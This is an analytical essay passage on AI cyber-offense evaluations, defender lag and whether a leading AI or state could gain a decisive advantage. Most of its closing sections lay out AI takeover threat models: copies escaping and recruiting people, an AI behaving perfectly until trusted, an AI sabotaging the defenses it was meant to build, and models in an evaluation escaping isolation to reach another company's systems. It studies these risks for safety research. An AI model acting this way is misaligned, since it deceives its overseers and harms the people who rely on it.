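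In The Last Ones, one of these simulated networks, an attacker who is already inside has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines to take over the whole network. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten, matching the earlier version of Mythos Preview.

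*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper by University of Surrey researchers, reports that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. This was in July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A defender who started patching on the day of the announcement and needed three months would have finished with about two weeks to spare.

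On harder work the gap is wider. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, making the browser run any code the attacker likes, while the most capable closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. The buffer against simple attacks may therefore be over while the buffer against the hardest ones still has months left.

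The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so criminals using those models normally would have more trouble than these scores suggest. Open-weight models do little to block misuse. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI asked again.

### Giving defenders the best models first

Anthropic tried to use the buffer by giving Mythos Preview only to a limited group of defensive partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing (Airbus Protect, 2026). The company said the model was too powerful for general release (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

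Anthropic says the model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser on its own, and AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models. But someone still has to fix the flaws, and Bono points out that each fix must keep the defenders' systems running and compatible with everything else. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect the immediate problem is that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

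Suppose a company's AI finds 100 flaws a month and its engineers can fix 60. After a six-month head start, the company has 240 unfixed flaws, which is four more months of work even if the AI finds nothing new. Better AI for finding flaws would add to this backlog. The company would do better to hire engineers, automate its testing, or fix the most dangerous flaws first.

Defenders outside the programme benefit only when a partner fixes software they also use. These fixes cover a lot, since almost everyone uses the same few operating systems and browsers, but many organisations also run their own software. If those organisations get a comparable model only when an open-weight one comes out, they get it on the same day as the attackers, with no head start.

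Defenders can lose a head start if they lose access to the model that gave it to them. In June 2026 the United States Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. A British bank that had to switch from one of these models to an open-weight one would have gone from having no lag to being about four to seven months behind. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guaranteed access and to keep open-weight models as a reserve, since few of them could afford to train frontier models as fast as the leaders do.

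### Whether weaker AI could hold off a leader

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has made the best-known argument that defenders could cope with an attacker who is ahead. *AI 2027* is a scenario with an ending in which a misaligned AI gains control of the world and kills nearly everyone, beginning with biological weapons. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) accepts the scenario's very fast progress for the sake of argument and asks what happens when defenders benefit from it as well as the attacker.

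He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes, even though it expects cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps by then. He wants defensive AI to be widely spread, with local control of physical security and individuals running AI that is loyal to them on their own machines. He argues only that an attacker would find a clean victory much harder than the scenario suggests, not that humans would win cleanly.

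Kokotajlo (2025), replying to Vitalik Buterin's essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that a friendly rival superintelligence could foil any particular plan, such as a biological attack, by preparing for it. But he expects a six-month lag to be too long during an intelligence explosion, because the stronger AI could think of a plan the defenders had missed or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier.

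Kokotajlo also thinks there may be no independent rivals left to build the defenses. In his 2028 scenario, the leading companies and their AIs buy, partner with or crush their competitors. And defenses alone wouldn't be enough. Even if France protected its power grid perfectly, it would still face an army of robots and drones built in the world's two largest economies. Buterin might reply that he only aimed to prevent a quick and total defeat, and Kokotajlo agrees that countermeasures could do that. They disagree more about what would happen afterwards.

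In the discussion, the researcher Tom Davidson replied that a lag of six months seems fine if both the defenses and the takeover need years of construction. The exposure formula leaves this out. If the attack takes $W$ months to carry out, the attacker has to finish before the defenders catch up, so it needs

$$W < L + T$$

Suppose an AI needs two years to build enough robots to rule without humans. Defenders who are six months behind and need three months to deploy defenses would be ready after nine months, 15 months before the AI. But an attack by hacking might take only a week, in which case it would be over long before the defenses were ready. Davidson's reply therefore works best where the attacker has to build something large and the defenders can tell what it is for.

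The speed of progress also matters, because a six-month lag becomes a wider gap as progress accelerates. The worst case Buterin described to 80,000 Hours is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies effective computing power by 100. Whoever found it could then find the other improvements before anyone else and take over. His argument that defenders with weaker AI can still succeed is much stronger without such a leap. Kokotajlo says that if superintelligence arrived later, that would also help, because there would be more time to build defenses.

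### What can make up for weaker AI

Defenders with an older model can sometimes compensate by running it more. AISI found that models got further into The Last Ones with more computing, up to the most it tested, and defenders can run the same kind of attack on their own networks to find security holes. If Kimi K3 has a one in ten chance of finishing on each attempt, and attempts are independent, it has a 61 percent chance of finishing at least once in nine attempts, which is about the chance the newer Mythos Preview had on a single attempt.

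More attempts help only if the weaker model sometimes succeeds, and Kimi K3 never achieved the hardest ExploitBench result. Cheap attempts can also all fail at the same step. By AISI's figures, one run of Claude Opus 4.6 on a simulated network cost as much as 71 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro. But V4-Pro didn't get as far into The Last Ones as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and wasn't the best model at hacking even then.

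Defenders can also see their own systems from the inside. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI engineers used frontier models to search their own research platform for setup mistakes. Defenders can search new code before attackers see it, as Google did when it used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for it to be fixed before release. But as in the flaw-finding model, a weaker search may miss flaws that a stronger one would find.

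Defenders can also make up for weaker AI by preparing their networks in advance. AISI tested Mythos Preview on networks with no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it can't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in March 2026 that AI models attack noisily enough for defenders to spot them fairly easily, though an attacker with better AI may learn to be quieter.

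In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and attributed the group to the Chinese state. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and it sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its work. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that AI attacks so far have exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and have not yet broken into systems with sound basic security.

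Some defenses don't depend on the defenders' AI, so work on them can begin before the attacker has the capability they guard against. If forecasters see that capability coming $F$ months ahead and such a defense takes $T$ months to prepare, the defender is exposed for $T - F$ months, or not at all if $F$ is larger. Suppose a power company needs a year to train staff to run its plant by hand. If it starts ten months before the attacker's AI can disable its computers, it is exposed for two months. A company that instead waits for AI good enough to patch those computers is exposed for nine months, six waiting for the AI and three patching.

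Disconnecting a system from outside networks can protect it from AI far more capable than its owner's, if the isolation is real. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in an evaluation it believed was isolated, had obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who set up the test, and note that any organisation can practise containment without owning a frontier model. A disconnected system can't get quick updates or use AI that runs in the cloud, and someone can still carry an attack in, as probably happened when Stuxnet reached Iran's centrifuges on USB drives.

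Defenders could also pool what they see. An attack campaign that looks like a single odd login to each of 50 companies may be obvious to someone who can see all 50. Bono argues that companies will share too little of this information, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they contributed. He expects them to spend too much on private protection instead, some of which only diverts attackers to someone else.

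### Where even a small lag is too much

The time needed to deploy defenses varies widely. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) distinguishes leading companies such as Google, which can quickly put new defensive AI to use, from "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software and have too few security staff. In a British government survey, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. For a trailing-edge organization, $T$ may be a year or more, which would leave it exposed even to attackers six months behind the frontier.

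Murphy and Stone think this neglect made some sense while skilled hackers were scarce and had richer targets. AI removes much of that protection by making each extra attack cheap. The National Cyber Security Centre estimates that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65 in early 2026. Companies tend to increase security spending sharply only after they have been attacked, and some of the small organisations with the tightest budgets run critical infrastructure. A leader who wanted to coerce a country could attack its water suppliers instead of its best-defended companies.

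Defenders may also fail to build a defense in time even when they have the technology for it. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Yudkowsky asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built one beforehand. This is only one example, but it raises the question of who would pay for a defense against an attack that hasn't happened.

Surprise is harder to compensate for. Both exposure formulas assume that defenders recognise the danger once their own AI reaches the necessary level. If the attacker invents something the defenders never think to look for, they start preparing only when the attack begins, and extra computing power spent on known dangers won't help. General measures such as backups and spare parts still do some good because they shorten recovery from any attack.

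Finally, defenders need AI they can trust. In the *AI 2027* ending that Buterin criticises, nobody learns in time how to make AI loyal, so a second-best system can't protect defenders if it shares the leader's hidden aims. Kokotajlo expects the work of making an AI trustworthy to set a careful company back by more than three months. If the companies are three months apart and this work takes four months, the best AI that defenders can rely on is seven months behind. If patching then takes three months, defenders are exposed for ten months.

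Untrustworthy AI could also secretly hold back the defenses it was supposed to invent. Davidson suggested a test in which human experts and the AI each list their 50 most promising defensive projects. If the experts think of an excellent one that the AI left out, the company has some evidence of sabotage and can train the AI against it. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the evidence meant. He said outsiders have plenty of good ideas for making OpenAI more accountable, and OpenAI's failure to adopt them hasn't persuaded most people that it has bad intentions. Davidson was more optimistic, though he thought it unlikely that a company would go to so much trouble.

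## Outmatching everyone else combined

A leader that could defeat any one company or country might still lose to all of them together. A decisive strategic advantage has to hold against everyone, so the opposition could include every government, every other AI system and all the world's workers and factories. The size of the lead needed depends heavily on whether these opponents fight together. Kokotajlo (2019) gives the example of the great powers of 1910, which kept one another from conquering most of the poorer world.

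### One opponent or eight

Suppose the leader has 20 percent of the world's resources, everyone else has 80 percent, and both sides turn resources into fighting units at the same rate. A united opposition then outnumbers the leader 4 to 1. To match it, each of the leader's units must be 4 times as effective under Lanchester's linear law, where extra numbers can't concentrate on a target, and 16 times as effective under his square law, where they can. With 30 percent of the resources, the leader's units must be about 2.3 times as effective under the linear law and 5.4 times under the square law.

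If eight countries hold 10 percent each and the leader fights them one after another, the leader needs units only twice as effective under the square law, because the squares of the eight small forces add up to an eighth of the square of one combined force. Under the linear law, the leader needs units 4 times as effective whether or not the rivals unite.

| Leader's share of resources | United opposition, linear law | United opposition, square law | Eight equal rivals in turn, square law |
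|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 81 | 10 |
| 20% | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 5.4 | 0.7 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

A figure below 1 means the leader could win with worse units than its rivals have. The last column also assumes that the leader never replaces its losses. If a leader with 20 percent and units equal to its rivals' beats one of the eight, it has 17.3 percent left. It could return to full strength before fighting the next by capturing 27 percent of what the defeated rival had, and Cortés grew stronger in much this way.

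### Half of the world's output

In the discussion under *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a reader proposed an upper limit on the advantage a leader could need. The reader argued that an AI with resources equal to more than half of the world's output could probably conquer the rest by military force, even without a special talent for persuasion or a hidden weakness to exploit, and that any cleverer route would require fewer resources. The reader also wanted a lower limit, perhaps based on how close the most persuasive people in history came to ruling the world, but gave no figure. Kokotajlo thought growth in world output was too hard to forecast for this purpose. He preferred to list the skills that could lead to a takeover and find a way to measure each one.

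The last row of the table shows that a leader with 50 percent of the world's resources breaks even under both laws, but breaking even is far from a decisive advantage. Under the ratio form of the contest function with a decisiveness of 2, a leader with 60 percent beats everyone else combined only 69 percent of the time. For a 99 percent chance of winning, it needs ten times their combined resources, or about 91 percent of the total.

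Greater wealth doesn't neutralize an opponent's nuclear weapons, as Russia's resistance to the far richer United States shows. In the late 1940s the United States made roughly half of the world's manufactured goods and had a nuclear monopoly, yet it may not have had a decisive advantage. So half of world output is a reasonable rough threshold for a conventional war, but too low for a world with several nuclear arsenals.

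### Several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could rival humanity in numbers without being any cleverer than people. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes about $10^{30}$ calculations and that one copy needs $10^{14}$ calculations a second to work. The computing power that trained it could then run it for

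$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 300 \text{ million years}$$

Its owner could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more chips and find ways to run each copy on fewer chips, which might increase their number to billions.

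These inputs are very uncertain. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be 30 million. Even 300 million copies would be outnumbered about 16 to 1 by the world's five billion people of working age. The copies would need four doublings to match that number. This would take 28 months if they multiplied as fast as the world's stock of AI chips has grown since 2022, and people could still turn off the computers for most of that time.

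Karnofsky thinks the AIs could get around this by using money, threats or promises of good treatment later to recruit people. Those people could rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities might not notice that an AI was using the property. Once the AIs had a headquarters with enough weapons, governments might hesitate to attack it, just as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Keeping the number of AIs low might not help much, because a single escaped system could copy itself onto any computers it managed to rent.

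He openly assumes that AI systems around the world coordinate against humans. If they do, having many AI companies provides little protection, since the contest is between all AIs and all people. If they don't, the 300 million copies would face other AIs as well as humans.

### Growing past everyone else

A leader might also come to dominate without fighting. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could simply grow until everyone else was negligible. Economies have recently doubled in size about every 30 years, and when all countries grow at the same rate, their relative sizes don't change. But if AI and robots did all the work, a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, and bigger economies might then grow faster. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

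$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's starting output and $k$ sets the pace. If one country starts with 60 units and the rest of the world with 40, then by the time the country has grown tenfold, the rest has grown only 2.5-fold. The country's share has risen from 60 to 86 percent. When it has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98 percent. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

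The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries traded freely with one another, they would together grow faster, so a leader has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest combined. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

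A country that stopped trading would also lose essential imports. No country makes advanced chips without machines and materials from many others. A reader of Kokotajlo's earlier essay raised a similar objection to his thought experiment about sending 1939 Germany back to 1910, saying it couldn't have bought the goods its army relied on. Davidson replies that if a sudden break cost every country two thirds of its output, a leader with 60 percent of the total would still have 60 percent. But the leader might suffer more than the others, and if it lost two thirds while they lost half, the two sides would have equal output. Davidson thinks the leader would more likely withdraw from trade gradually.

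Davidson finds the objection that followers can copy the most convincing. American AI could do the world's cognitive work, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are elsewhere. American companies would compete to sell AI that taught, for example, German workers to build better robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next ones there too. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made the country richer. Davidson expects it to try only if a small group seized power, or if a group of allied countries set out to exclude authoritarian ones. He isn't sure whether the attempt would succeed.

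His argument can be turned into a time lead. Suppose a leader's output doubles every $D$ months while everyone else's stays the same. If the leader starts with a share $s$ of world output, it reaches half after

$$D \times \log_2 \frac{1-s}{s}$$

| Leader | Lead needed if output doubles yearly | Lead needed if output doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Country with 25% of world output | 19 months | 1.6 months |
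| Country with 1% of world output | 80 months | 6.6 months |
| Company with $1 trillion of physical capital against the world's $400 trillion | 104 months | 8.6 months |

Davidson's example assumes that the company's capital doubles every month for nine months. He originally guessed that physical capital would double about once a year soon after human-level AI arrived, but he now thinks faster growth is more plausible. The measured gap between America and China is roughly seven months. To reach half of the world's total output within a lead of that length, the United States would have to double its output about every four and a half months.

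A commenter on the discussion post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks a head start of years would "definitely" let even a small nation do so, and that months "maybe" would. The commenter expects far fewer leaks once AI does the research, because no humans will know the secrets. In a related exchange, someone imagined Israel with 5 percent of the world's computing power and a six-month lead over the United States, then withdrew the example because America's much larger stock of chips would let it catch up quickly.

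*Decisive Economic Advantage* simulates one leader and one follower under 4,000 combinations of assumptions to test whether an early lead grows or fades. In 40 to 60 percent of runs, depending on the setup, the leader's income from AI reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. This typically took about ten years when AI improved itself, and three years in the fastest cases. A weak response by the follower when the leader's income was twice its own worked better than a strong response once the leader's income was five or ten times its own.

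These percentages reflect the assumptions used in the runs, so they aren't estimates of how likely the outcome is. The model also includes only two blocs and leaves out alliances and armies. A third country selling chips to the follower could change the result, as could a missile strike.

### A major power and a company

Christiano accepts that a major power could pull ahead of the others and "eventually be able to win a war handily", but he doubts that a company could. He says a company with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large part of the world's spending and would be more like a coalition of states than a project. A company with less would need to sell its technology to keep up with competitors that sell theirs.

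Kokotajlo answers that a company could gain control of a state instead of fighting it. Under Lanchester's linear law, a company outnumbered 400 to 1, as in Davidson's example, would need units 400 times as effective as its opponents'. Under the square law, it would need units 160,000 times as effective. If it took over the United States government and kept the country working, it would have a quarter of the world's resources. The rest of the world would then have three times as much, so the company would need units 3 times as effective under the linear law and 9 times as effective under the square law.

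Such a company would have to win over or deceive the government before it intervened. Kokotajlo himself doubts that a company could take over the world by selling products, however good, because it would attract attention and be taxed, copied or nationalised. Christiano's distinction therefore depends on how easily a company could capture a state, which is hard to judge from the size of its lead over other AI developers.

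### Sabotage before the threshold

All these routes take time, and Davidson deliberately leaves out what rivals might do by force in the meantime. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would sabotage any project that seemed close to dominance, and that this threat already deters states from seeking it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

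*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state has reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project whether or not the rival can control what it builds, because the rival could use a superintelligence to subdue the state, and an uncontrolled one could destroy it. The state would begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly hack cooling systems or power plants, and at worst fire missiles at data centers. The rival could bury its data centers, but they would take three to five times as long to build, and saboteurs could strike during construction.

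Rivals don't need to unite to sabotage a leader's project. If five rivals each had an independent 30 percent chance of disabling it, the project would survive all of them only 17 percent of the time. A leader could be stronger than all its rivals combined and still lose its project to a single successful attack. In practice the chances aren't independent, since a defense that stops one country's hackers will probably stop others too.

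To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make clear which acts would provoke which response, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centers, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses.

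Critics doubt that states would behave this way. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi points out that each side must believe the other takes superintelligence seriously and would attack. States have rarely launched preventive strikes even when the danger was clearer, and North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly guessed that nobody would go far enough to stop it. A superintelligence project is harder to recognise than a bomb, and a government that didn't want a crisis could persuade itself that nothing unusual was happening.

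Sabotage might also achieve little. thezvi thinks it could cause a delay of a few months at most, and less as AI takes over more of the error checking. A six-month delay would erase nearly all of a seven-month lead, but only a quarter of a two-year one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that algorithms and chips would keep improving whatever happened to particular data centers. Eventually a developer might train a dangerous system on computers spread across many places, leaving no single target to attack. They expect deterrence to slow progress temporarily but not stop it.

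They also worry about what happens if data centers become hard to hack. Missiles would then be the only remaining threat, and a government might fire at a building it wrongly believed housed its rival's most advanced project. Katzke and Futerman think a state might risk such a strike, hoping that the other side would not start a nuclear war over it. In their view, a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand the stakes, don't know about the project, or think they can win the race. But if rivals think they can win, the race is probably close and the leader can't be sure of victory.

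MAIM is therefore strongest against a large, visible government project whose rivals expect it to succeed. It would do less against a company that quietly improved its algorithms or an AI that had already copied itself to computers in several countries.

### Whether the opposition would unite

Kokotajlo doubts what he describes as a common belief, that coalitions will form to balance whoever pulls ahead. The second to tenth strongest countries could always gang up on the strongest, he argues, and usually don't. Countries did ally repeatedly against Napoleon, but France defeated or outlasted five coalitions, partly because their members made peace separately. The sixth took Paris in 1814, after France had lost most of an army in Russia.

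The arithmetic shows why coalition members are tempted to stay out. In the earlier example, the leader has 20 percent of the world's resources and faces eight equal rivals. If its units are four times as effective as theirs, then under the square law it can beat any three rivals together and fights four to a draw, so five are enough to defeat it. Each rival would prefer to be one of the three that stay out. If the leader recruits two of the eight as allies, its side can beat the other six. A leader would therefore gain a lot by offering a few rivals favorable terms early on.

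Rivals would also have to pool the ideas they hoard. Kokotajlo expects a large coalition to leak too much to the leader for that to work, and thinks projects would more likely form two or three coalitions of about equal strength. Christiano replies that rivals don't need a formal alliance, because companies already license their inventions to one another.

Davidson considers another reason why a winning coalition might not form. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone invited to join the 51 therefore has reason to worry about being excluded later. He thinks a shared ideology, or AI that enforced a promise never to split, might reassure them. AI-enforced promises would also help the opposition stay together.

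AI systems, like countries, may have to choose whether to join a side or stay out. Suppose one AI controls 20 percent of the world's resources, other AIs control 40 percent, and humans keep direct control of the remaining 40. Under the square law, the first AI needs units 16 times as effective to match its opponents if the other AIs help the humans, and 4 times as effective if they stay out. If they join the first AI, its side can match the humans with units less than half as effective. The outcome could therefore depend more on what the other AIs do than on how much better the leading one is.

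In 80,000 Hours' July 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky guesses that many of the obstacles to an AI takeover would come from the difficulty of coordinating AIs from different companies. Responsible companies could use their own AIs to find and counter ones that had gone rogue, and he says that the side with 90 percent of the resources usually wins. But if almost all AIs were trying to take over, he thinks humans would be in serious trouble even if each AI had its own reasons, because the AIs wouldn't need a common plan to overwhelm people who relied on them for protection.

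An AI might also bargain with the leader for a share of control, but it would have to trust the leader to keep the deal after winning, when nobody could enforce it. Cortés's allies made the mistake of trusting him in this way. An AI might do better by staying with the humans if its developers had promised it something worthwhile and it believed them.

Waiting could be the best strategy for an AI that wants power. Karnofsky describes an AI that behaves perfectly until people have put it in charge of nearly everything, so they have no evidence against it. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that a newer model might replace it first and might not share its goals. An AI that expected to be replaced would have a reason to act sooner, while it was weaker and other AIs had less to gain by joining it.
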